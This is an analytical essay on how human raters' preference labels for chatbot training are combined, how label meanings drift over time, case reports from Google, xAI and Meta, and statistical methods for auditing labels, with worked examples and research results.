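Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 contradictions in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers. In each, one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to misreading and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

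The researchers examined only contradictory ratings, so the 25 non-attitudes don't mean that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers decided that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting, so they counted all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

The wording test in PluriHarms is more persuasive. It uses three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Most raters were fairly consistent, but there were too many inconsistent ones to ignore. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

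### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

The paper's most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts, comes from PluriHarms alone. PluriHarms raters never scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency by grouping prompts by theme. They divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 0 means that the rater scores a theme uniformly, and they read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

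This measure can penalise careful raters. Suppose there are six prompts about self-harm and six about finance, each set with three mild and three dangerous prompts. One rater judges by topic, giving every self-harm prompt 90 and every finance prompt 10. Her scores never vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Another rater judges each request, giving the mild ones 10 and the dangerous ones 90. Her ratio is about 1.1, which makes her look like someone scoring at random. PluriHarms contains many prompts of different severity on similar themes, so the problem could affect real raters.

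The figure is also doubtful. To produce it, the researchers split raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, drew panels of five from each, and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. According to an appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) changed verdict with the consistent half and 11 with the inconsistent half. Together they make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them, though the paper doesn't explain this. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the researchers removed half of the raters at random, and some close votes surely would.

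The claim that filtering moves the average rating by 13 points has a similar problem. The consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher than the inconsistent half. If the halves are the same size, dropping either one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The filter could remove people with a minority opinion, but it probably wouldn't remove a demographic minority. Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, sex, politics and similar traits barely predicted inconsistency, although with 97 raters in that analysis they could have missed effects in small groups. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, so the filter mostly removes people who find fewer requests harmful. A chatbot trained on the remaining labels would refuse more often. An owner with a strict policy might want that, but an owner polling the public would lose many of the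 people on one side of the argument.

Repeating identical items and discarding labels before discarding raters would be safer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If raters contradict themselves mainly on greetings, the owner can drop greetings from the data and keep the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether any such filtering produces a better reward model.

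### How the training formula counts votes

Suppose raters still sincerely and consistently disagree after the owner has done all this. Suppose there is also a third paracetamol answer, C, which gives the correct limit at the end of five rambling paragraphs. Sixty per cent of raters put caution first and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want a figure and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average win rate |
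|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ask a pharmacist) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (states the limit) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (rambles, then states the limit) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so a pairwise majority vote picks A. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same number of comparisons for each pair picks B. Training fits the scores so that each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed one, which ranks the answers by average win rate. The scores are 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C, so the model predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do.

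Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general when there is hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which question they were answering. With unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

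B is a reasonable winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters put A last. But the owner may never have chosen this rule, and the result depends on decisions that look purely technical. If the owner leaves C out, A wins by 0.41. A also wins if the owner keeps C but shows raters A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Whoever decides which answers raters compare, and how often, can therefore change the winner without changing the guidelines or any vote.

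The Borda count also rewards lying. If a third of A's supporters falsely said that they preferred C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 60%, level with A's. Raters paid by the task, who can't see the other votes, probably won't bother to do this, but an organised group of users whose clicks feed into training might.

A comparison also leaves out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on university applications. Most pupils come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for poorer students. As an illustration, suppose the information causes one unit of annoyance to each of the 80% who don't need it and gives ten units of benefit to each of the other 20%. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units of benefit per pupil. But 80% of the votes go against mentioning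 the grants, which produces a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of leaving them out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. They also proved that ordinary training does rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. The effect of disagreement therefore depends on its cause. Rater errors that affect all answers alike do little damage to the ranking, but the majority can outvote a minority with a strong need every time.

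### Other rules, and who sets the weights

The simplest alternative is to train a separate reward model for each criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's early data, which had separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

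| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model almost never failed on jailbreaks, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. An owner with separate models for harmlessness and helpfulness can see where the two conflict and set their weights openly. The owner has to record which question the raters were answering for each label, and may need to pay for two sets of labels. The table doesn't show how well a weighted combination of the separate models would work, and separating them doesn't resolve disagreements between raters about harm itself.

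The owner can instead keep the distribution of opinion. The last two rows of the table come from a model that gives each answer a range of scores. Answer A to the paracetamol question would get a wide range, because most raters like it best and the rest like it least. The model learns these ranges from ordinary comparisons, without knowing who made them or why. In one version of the method, a measure of how much variation the visible text explains was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but fell to 0.53 when the two were mixed. An owner could treat such a drop as a warning that its raters were answering different questions.

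The distributional model, which keeps the range of scores for each answer, was vulnerable to more jailbreaks than the standard model when the researchers compared average scores. It was vulnerable to far fewer when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. These tests were of reward models, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently. The owner has considerable power in setting the percentile. Scoring by the bottom 1% comes close to giving the harshest judges a veto, which is reasonable for instructions on making weapons but would let any small faction block an answer about politics.

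Jury learning makes the choice of voters explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts how each individual rater in a dataset would label a new item. The person running the system specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The program repeatedly draws matching raters and combines their predicted votes. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which would help anyone challenging it.

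Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset implied, and using these juries changed 14% of the decisions. The model that predicted individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62 points, against 1.05 for a standard model that gave everyone the same prediction. Li and colleagues likewise found that fitting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of their harm scores, though much error remained.

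The 14% figure shows that the jury's membership affects the decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. The method also needs many labels from each rater, along with personal details that raters may not want to give an intermediary. The jurors never see the comment, so Coyne's argument that a representative panel can have authority doesn't easily apply to a forecast of how the panel would have voted.

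Group-robust training aims to protect whichever group the model serves worst. In the earlier example of a test that removes a minority, 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority chose the owner's answer on a contested item before the removal. Ordinary training predicts the overall share, 74%. Its average prediction penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each vote, is 0.41 for the majority and 1.24 for the minority. Group-robust training minimises the larger penalty by predicting 50%, which gives both groups a penalty of 0.69 and shrinks the reward gap from 1.05 to zero. Training then stops pushing the chatbot either way on this question, so the chatbot's behaviour depends on its other training.

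Under this rule a group of 2% counts as much as a group of 98%, so whoever defines the groups has most of the power. A minority that the owner hasn't defined as a group gets no protection. The method also requires data on each rater's group. If one group's labels are mostly random, no model can get the group's penalty below 0.69, and training will pull every reward gap towards zero to reduce that penalty. Before using group-robust training, an owner should repeat items to check that each group's raters answer consistently.

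## How a label's meaning changes while its name stays the same

Every method of combining votes assumes that the raters answered the same question. Drift, in which raters come to apply the same label to different things, can break that assumption during a year-long project even if the text on their screens never changes.

Suppose that in January raters count a missing warning about cold remedies as harmful, and 80% of them judge answer A, which sends the man to a pharmacist, less harmful than answer B, which gives only the daily paracetamol limit. By June they count only false statements as harmful, and 30% choose A. If the owner pools equal numbers of labels from the two months, A has 55% of the votes, and the reward model learns a mild preference for A, with a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. That preference fits neither month's definition, because the January labels alone would give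 a gap of 1.39 in A's favour and the June labels alone a gap of 0.85 in B's.

### Shifts in everyday work

When the owner of a labelling scheme revises its guidelines, an old label name can get a new definition. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. One said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently, and a contractor made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Project Lily. The day after a revision, raters who have read it and raters who haven't may label the same answer differently. Unless the owner stores the guideline version with each label, nobody can later tell which labels followed which version.

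Some definitions change without any revision to the written guidelines. Suppose a rater asks in a shared chat room, like the one for InstructGPT, whether answer B is harmful. A researcher replies that it isn't, because the man never mentioned a cold remedy, and everyone online that afternoon adopts the ruling. Someone who compared the January and June versions of the guidelines would find no difference.

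Raters also learn which labels pass review. At GlobalLogic, raters who scored the same item differently had to meet to settle the difference. One rater told the Guardian that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their answers. Casilli, a sociologist the newspaper consulted, said people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group. After enough of these meetings, "harmful" may mean whatever the most persistent raters think it means, and its meaning may change again when they leave.

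A label's meaning can change when the people applying it change. In September 2025, xAI laid off nearly 500 people, a third of its data annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). It cut generalist "tutors", its name for raters, to concentrate on specialists. This kind of change could make "accurate" a stricter label. A pharmacist would probably mark answer B down for the missing warning, while a generalist who looked up the daily limit and found it correct would pass the answer.

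Replacing an AI judge is like replacing every annotator at once, and the new judge may rank the same principles differently, as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did. If the old judge gives answer A a 75% probability of being better than answer B and the new one gives it 45%, the reward gap moves from 1.10 in A's favour to 0.20 in B's.

### When harmful answers become rare

A change in the mix of items can change what a label means even if the guidelines, raters and reviewers stay the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the blue share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group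 was calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements hardly changed.

Six further studies varied the conditions.

| Study | Students analysed | What the researchers did | What happened to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Cut blue dots from 50% to 6% | "Blue" widened |
| 2 | 39 | Warned students that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | Told some students to be consistent, and offered some of those a bonus | Widened |
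| 4 | 37 | Cut blue dots abruptly for some students | Widened about as much as with a gradual cut |
| 5 | 22 | Raised blue dots from 6% to 50% | "Blue" narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Cut threatening faces from 50% to 6% | "Threat" widened |
| 7 | 84 | Cut unethical research proposals from 33% to 4% | "Unethical" widened |

In the third study, a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The effect was slightly larger when students were told to be consistent without being offered a bonus than when they were given no instruction. A small prize for five people out of dozens is a weak incentive, so checking every rater's consistency might work better.

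The seventh study is the most similar to text labelling. Students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

A developer creates similar conditions whenever training succeeds. Suppose raters check 1,000 answers, of which 200 are plainly dangerous and 200 are borderline, like answer B. They flag all of the dangerous answers and a tenth of the borderline ones, 220 in total. A year later, only 20 answers are dangerous and 200 are still borderline. Raters now flag all of the dangerous answers and half of the borderline ones, 120 in total. Dangerous answers have fallen by 90%, but the owner's figures show a fall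 of only 45%. Further training on these labels would teach the chatbot to avoid answers that raters accepted a year earlier.

Unlike paid raters, the students in these experiments had no written definition of "blue" or "threat" and no reference answers, either of which might hold a rater's standard steady. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the effect with many studies, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare because they become more reluctant to call a doubtful item a target. Raters who followed that pattern would overlook some of the 20 dangerous answers, and the owner's figures would exaggerate the model's progress. An owner should therefore expect raters' thresholds to move as its model improves, but should not assume they will become stricter.

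Preference comparisons avoid part of this problem because they have no threshold that can shift. But "chosen" and "rejected" only rank answers against each other, so neither label indicates a fixed level of quality. A rejected answer from a 2026 model may be better than a chosen answer from 2022.

### Criteria that follow the model's answers

Owners also change their minds when they see what a model produces. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a test of EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. The tool suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each. The user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

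Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked on the task the researchers supplied, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Five changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two had required the entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output that included even one other kind of entity. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of them were proper nouns.

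Shankar and colleagues call this change in meaning criteria drift. They argue that people need criteria to grade outputs, but also need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants' ratings of how well the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6. The researchers attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. One participant twice gave a bad mark just to stay consistent with earlier marks, which keeps a label stable but records a judgement the grader no longer holds.

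The evidence is limited to nine volunteers in short sessions, and the study ended before anyone deployed the checks. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour, but they didn't test this. The participants also wrote the criteria and did the grading themselves, whereas in a commercial scheme the owner's changes have to reach hundreds of raters, and some will hear of them late.

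Such a change is hard for an outsider to judge, as the proper-noun example shows. The participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have relaxed it to a level the model could meet. Either way, the criterion keeps its name and more outputs pass.

An owner can reduce this kind of drift by grading outputs before writing definitions. The two participants who graded first found it useful, and another, who hadn't, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples. But the problem returns with each new model, whose outputs can raise questions the old ones didn't. One participant asked whether they would have to repeat the entire process to maintain their checks.

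### What power adds

Most of these shifts could happen in a volunteer project, but power makes some more likely to last. The label owner rules on doubtful cases, and raters who keep to an older meaning risk losing work. Outsiders rarely see the guidelines, so they can rely only on the label's name and the final score. Investors, customers and regulators judge the owner on scores that its own labels produce.

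Suppose an owner makes 40 rulings, 20 that widen "unsafe" and 20 that narrow it. The widening rulings raise the reported rate of unsafe answers, so managers review them and reverse half. Nobody questions the narrowing rulings, because they lower the rate. That leaves 20 narrowing rulings and 10 widening ones, so the category shrinks even though the owner made every ruling in good faith.

A company that fears a scandal or sells safety filters may instead gain from a wide definition of "unsafe", and users then have reasonable requests refused.

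### A constructed case: fewer refusals

The following case is invented. A company's chatbot refuses 300 of 1,000 test questions about medicines, many of them harmless. In January, managers ask for no more than 100 refusals by June and a lower share of unsafe answers.

1. In January, "unsafe" means any answer that could injure someone who follows it. Raters apply it to answers that leave out an important warning.
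2. In February a rater asks in the chat room about an answer like B. A policy lead replies that it is safe, because the user didn't mention other medicines. This is a reasonable reading.
3. In March reviewers extend the ruling to missing warnings about alcohol and liver disease. Raters who still mark these answers unsafe see their review scores fall, and most of them stop.
4. In April the owner rewrites the guidelines to match what raters are doing. "Unsafe" now means a false statement that could cause injury. Missing warnings go under "completeness", which has little weight in training.
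5. In May the owner updates its reference answers. The few raters who still use the January meaning fail the hidden tests and leave the project.

By June the chatbot has learned to refuse less often and to leave out more warnings.

| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 300 | 100 |
| Answers given | 700 | 900 |
| Answers with a dangerous false statement | 7 | 9 |
| Answers that only leave out an important warning | 28 | 90 |
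| Unsafe by the January definition | 35 (5%) | 99 (11%) |
| Unsafe by the June definition | 7 (1%) | 9 (1%) |

The company reports that refusals fell from 30% to 10% and unsafe answers from 5% to 1%. Each figure is correct under the definition raters used at the time. But the share of unsafe answers more than doubled under the January definition and didn't change under the June one, so the reported improvement in safety comes entirely from the change of definition.

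The change may still have been worthwhile, since 200 more people got an answer and the January definition may have been too broad. But 62 more answers left out an important warning, and because the figures never showed this, nobody had to decide whether it was acceptable.

### Telling a correction from drift

The owner of a labelling scheme should change definitions that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI had good reason to drop "potentially harmful", and Anthropic had good reason to stop rewarding evasive answers. Shankar and colleagues compare revising definitions to teaching, where instructors revise a marking scheme after seeing students' common errors and regrade the earlier work.

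Whether a label's definition should change depends partly on the concept. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. "Better" is a relative label like "ripe", but "unsafe" should behave more like "assault", because a missing warning doesn't become more or less dangerous when other answers change.

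The grounds a company needs for changing a label also depend on the role it has given its raters. If the labels record the company's own judgement, it can change its mind. If they record facts about medicines, it needs new evidence, and if they record public opinion, it needs a new poll.

A correction leaves a record, which drift usually doesn't. The owner writes down the old and new wording, the date, who decided, and any rulings made in chat rooms. The record also gives the reasons for the change, which should identify cases that the old definition got wrong. A target for refusals is a reason to review the definition, but it isn't evidence that answers without warnings are safe.

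The owner must also redo or retire the old labels. In the constructed case, relabelling the 28 January answers that only left out a warning would have shown that the unsafe rate was 1% throughout. Anthropic published its new instruction on evasive answers and the reason for it, but then tested its AI judge against models trained on the old labels, which it had not redone.

This work costs money, though an owner can limit it to items that the new definition affects. Owners may also object that published definitions help people get around a filter, but they can keep the record private and show it to an auditor. The auditor can then use statistical tests to look for unrecorded changes. A company could keep a complete record, narrow "unsafe" openly, relabel everything and still be wrong, but its critics would know what to argue against.

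### Google, xAI and Meta

In December 2024, Google reportedly stopped letting GlobalLogic's raters skip tasks because they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or maths. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on internal guidance that TechCrunch saw, raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. They could still skip prompts that were missing a lot of information or had harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to someone better qualified.

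Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson said the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were supposed to rate only what they understood.

This was a written change of policy that the public learned about through a leak. Whether the meaning of "accurate" changed depends on what Google did with the notes. If it set aside ratings from people who said they lacked the knowledge, the label may have kept its meaning, but if it pooled them with the rest, a high score on a medical prompt could now come from someone who had checked only the formatting. In the investigation that Casilli reproduces, a rater said he recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and maths, with no knowledge of either. But the earlier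 standard was not strict. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, that included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

The stronger evidence that a label changed at Google dates from April 2025, when GlobalLogic sent raters new guidelines, which the Guardian saw. Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore and lies no longer counted as a safety violation if the model was only repeating them. Rachael Sawyer, a rater since March 2024, said the model previously could not use racial slurs at all, but since February could repeat one the user had typed.

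Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added a clause to its public rules for generative AI that allowed exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweighed the harm. The Guardian wrote that the new guidelines appeared to put that clause into practice.

If Sawyer's memory is right, "safety violation" came to cover less while keeping its name, which fits the definition of drift. The evidence for the earlier rule is mainly her account, since the Guardian describes only the new document. The change could be a correction, because a model that can't repeat a slur can't translate an abusive message for the person who received it. But Google has denied changing its policy rather than giving a reason for the change, and it hasn't said whether anyone relabelled older answers.

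In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described a document that new tutors at xAI had to study before rating its chatbot, Grok. It told them to look out for "woke ideology", which it called "a breeding ground for bias", and listed ten principles, including "be unbiased". It also rated sample answers as shining examples or as violations. Four workers said the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs. Another, with experience elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

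Two of the samples show how much a label's meaning depends on the examples given for it. An answer about the US government's response to the border crisis broke the principles because it left out the government's critics. Another answer said that people can be racist against white people, then added that the effects may differ from those of racism against marginalised groups. This also counted as a violation, partly because the addition weakened what should have been "a hard yes". xAI could defend treating them differently by saying that the questions differ, since its document also warned against claiming that both sides have merit when they don't. But a tutor still has to guess which example applies to a new question.

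The document reflects a political position that Musk had stated publicly, so it is evidence of an owner's power to define "unbiased". It doesn't show drift in the label's meaning or a change of policy, because Business Insider doesn't compare it with an earlier version.

Meta changed its chatbot rules after journalists exposed them. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines allowed chatbots to flirt with children and generate racist arguments (Salon, *Meta let its AI chatbot creep on young children*, 2025). Meta confirmed that the 200-page document was authentic, called the passages on children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also admitted that it had enforced its rules inconsistently (Particle.news, *Meta Confirms AI Guidelines Letting Chatbots Flirt With Children*). Later guidelines for contractors banned romantic roleplay involving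 minors (Particle.news, *Meta Tightens Chatbot Rules After Leak Shows Stricter Child-Safety Bans*).

The correction was necessary, but Meta made it only after outsiders had read the rules. Calling the passages erroneous partly explains the change, but not how they got into the document. The coverage doesn't establish whether Meta withdrew the labels that contractors had produced under the old rules. If it didn't, answers that the company now forbids could still be labelled acceptable in its training data.

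The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) reports that Meta quietly revised its rules that spring to restrict posts that contain the word "antifa" alongside "content-level threat signals". Meta pointed to a transparency report from March that mentions the policy but doesn't explain what a threat signal is. It didn't answer a question about whether it had discussed the rule with the Trump administration. Low-paid contractors do much of the enforcement, and The Intercept notes that their interpretations can vary. Until Meta defines the term, its meaning will depend on what those contractors and their reviewers treat as a threat, and it could change again without another revision. The case concerns the moderation of users' posts, but raters giving feedback on a model would face the same difficulty.

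## Auditing labels for drift and bias

Outsiders can't tell from a label's name whether its meaning has changed, and the label owner may not know either. An auditor can look for drift by comparing labels from different dates, and for bias by comparing what raters rewarded with the criteria in their guidelines. Both checks depend on records that the owner has to start keeping before anyone suspects a problem.

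### Collecting the records

The auditor needs enough records to work out how any given label came about.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates | Which definition a rater was using when she labelled an item |
| Rulings on hard cases, including those made in chat rooms | Whether the owner changed a definition without changing the text |
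| Each rater's own labels, with the time and a code for the rater | How far raters disagreed before the owner combined their votes |
| Rater removals, with the test items each person failed | Whether the tests removed careless raters or dissenting ones |
| The code that combines the labels | How the owner treated ties, "cannot judge" replies and discarded labels |

If an AI judge supplied the labels, the auditor also needs the judge's version, its prompt and any adjustment to its answers, such as the limits Anthropic put on its judge's labels.

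Researchers have proposed standard forms for some of these records. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which accompany a language dataset and describe, among other things, whose language it contains and who annotated it. *CrowdWorkSheets* concentrates on the labelling, with questions about the wording of the task, the choice of raters, the platform, the analysis of the labels, and the dataset's release and upkeep. One question is whether some perspectives would be harmful to include and, if so, how the developer screened them out. If the developer did screen them out, an honest answer would show that it selected raters partly for their opinions, which a pass mark on an entry test would hide.

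The framework also includes a question about whether any definitions might change in a way that makes the dataset less useful. This is a good question when a dataset is released, but it doesn't require a log of each change, and the developer writes the answers.

In the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* (2021), Miceli and Martin Schuessler reflect on their fieldwork at the image-labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and argue that documentation should make explicit "the actors, hierarchies, and rationale behind the labels". For the Sofia face-labelling project, this would mean listing the seven ethnicities and also recording who chose them and why, which the owner may be less willing to write down. But owners benefit from cooperating, because, as the original study by Miceli and colleagues points out, knowledge about how to label often exists only in experienced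 workers' heads and a company loses it when they leave.

A combination of age, region and ethnicity in a rater's records can identify them even without a name. An auditor usually needs only a code for each rater and can ask for the demographic details as group-level figures.

### Relabelling an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of items that raters relabel at intervals. Because the items stay the same, a change in the labels must come from the raters, the instructions or chance. The set should include many borderline items, where definitions usually shift first. Its owner should keep it out of the training data and out of any test that affects pay. Otherwise raters may learn the expected answers, and their labels will look stable because they remember them.

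Suppose an owner's anchor set contains 400 answers about medicines. Raters flag 88 of them as unsafe under version 1 of the guidelines and 60 under version 2.

| | Flagged under version 2 | Not flagged under version 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged under version 1 | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| Not flagged under version 1 | 12 | 300 | 312 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The flagged share has fallen from 22% to 15%, but raters make mistakes, so some of the change could be chance. McNemar's test uses only the 52 items whose label changed. If the two versions were equally strict and the raters equally careful, each of those items would be as likely to lose its flag as to gain one, and about 26 would go each way. In fact 40 lost the flag and 12 gained it. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

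(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 784/52 ≈ 15.1

When nothing has changed, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 15.1 is strong evidence that "unsafe" has narrowed.

The test can miss the same shift in a smaller anchor set. With 100 items and the same proportions, 10 would lose the flag and 3 would gain it, giving a statistic of 49/13, or 3.77, just short of the threshold. Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. An owner that runs the test monthly for a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the label never changes. Raising the threshold to about 8.2 would reduce that chance to roughly 5%, and the shift in the original example would still be clear.

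McNemar's test also misses changes that cancel out. If 26 items lost the flag and 26 gained it, the statistic would be zero even though 13% of the items had changed category. The auditor should therefore read the items that moved. If most of the 40 are answers that leave out a warning, and most of the 12 are answers that wrongly alarm the reader, the label now covers different things, even if the totals match.

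The test treats each changed item as separate evidence. If the same five people label all 400 items, a single labeller who changes her mind about alcohol warnings could change a dozen labels at once, and 15.1 would overstate the evidence. Dividing the items among many small panels reduces this problem.

### Separating raters from guidelines

The anchor set shows that the label has moved but not why. Some raters have left and others have joined by the time the owner introduces version 2, so either the new guidelines or the new raters could be responsible. The auditor can separate the two effects by having both old and new raters label the set under both versions of the guidelines. Suppose they flag the following numbers of items out of 400.

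| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who joined before the change | 88 | 66 | 22 |
| Raters who joined after the change | 84 | 60 | 24 |

Changing the guidelines removes 22 flags among the old raters and 24 among the new ones, or 23 on average. Changing the raters removes 4 flags under version 1 and 6 under version 2, or 5 on average. The two averages add up to the whole fall from 88 to 60, and most of it comes from the guidelines. Correcting the guidelines would therefore probably restore the old meaning, whereas if the raters had caused most of the fall, the owner would need to look at hiring and training.

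If the new guidelines had removed 40 flags among new raters but only 5 among experienced ones, the averages would be misleading. One likely explanation would be that the experienced raters were still using the old definition.

Old raters complicate the design because they can't forget version 2 before labelling under version 1. The auditor can randomly assign half of them to each version, which at least stops them from copying their own earlier answers. New raters see only the written text of version 1, not the rulings that old raters picked up in the chat room. If the two groups' labels differ widely under version 1, unrecorded rulings may be the reason, and the auditor can ask the old raters what they were told.

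The same design works for AI judges, with the old and new models in place of the two groups of raters, and it costs much less. The owner needs access to the old model, which may be impossible if another company hosted it and has withdrawn it.

### Recovering the scheme that raters applied

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished comparisons. Several teams have developed methods to infer the principles that would explain the labels.

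*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the method Anthropic used to label data from written principles. A language model reads one comparison at a time, including which answer won, and suggests principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. For every comparison, the language model then records whether each remaining principle favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply. The program discards principles that predict the labels badly or apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

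To check the surviving principles, the team gave them to an AI judge and measured how well it reproduced the original labels. Ordinary data made this test too easy, because language models' default choices already match most people's preferences. The team therefore reversed the labels on part of AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with four human annotators each. The judge matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with principles extracted from other reversed labels. So the method can recover a scheme that conflicts with the judge's default choices, though a third of the labels remained unexplained. The result also depended on the judge, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

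The team then looked for undesirable principles in three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, voters chose the answer that the judge considered "overly lengthy" about 57% of the time, compared with 58% in PRISM and 52% in AlpacaEval. In AlpacaEval, people chose a numbered list in 73% of the comparisons where that principle applied, but those were only 12% of the total. Answers that put neutrality above information won 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena, so an owner that pooled those two datasets would be training on opposite preferences.

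Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles correlate with the labels but may not be the raters' reasons, and that several different lists may fit the same data equally well. This is a serious limitation when the audit is about particular people. The team found that one regional group in PRISM seemed to prefer concise answers, but they based this on 30 comparisons and had too little data to test it on new ones. They also note that someone could pick whichever explanation suited a prejudice.

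#### What the answers allow raters to express

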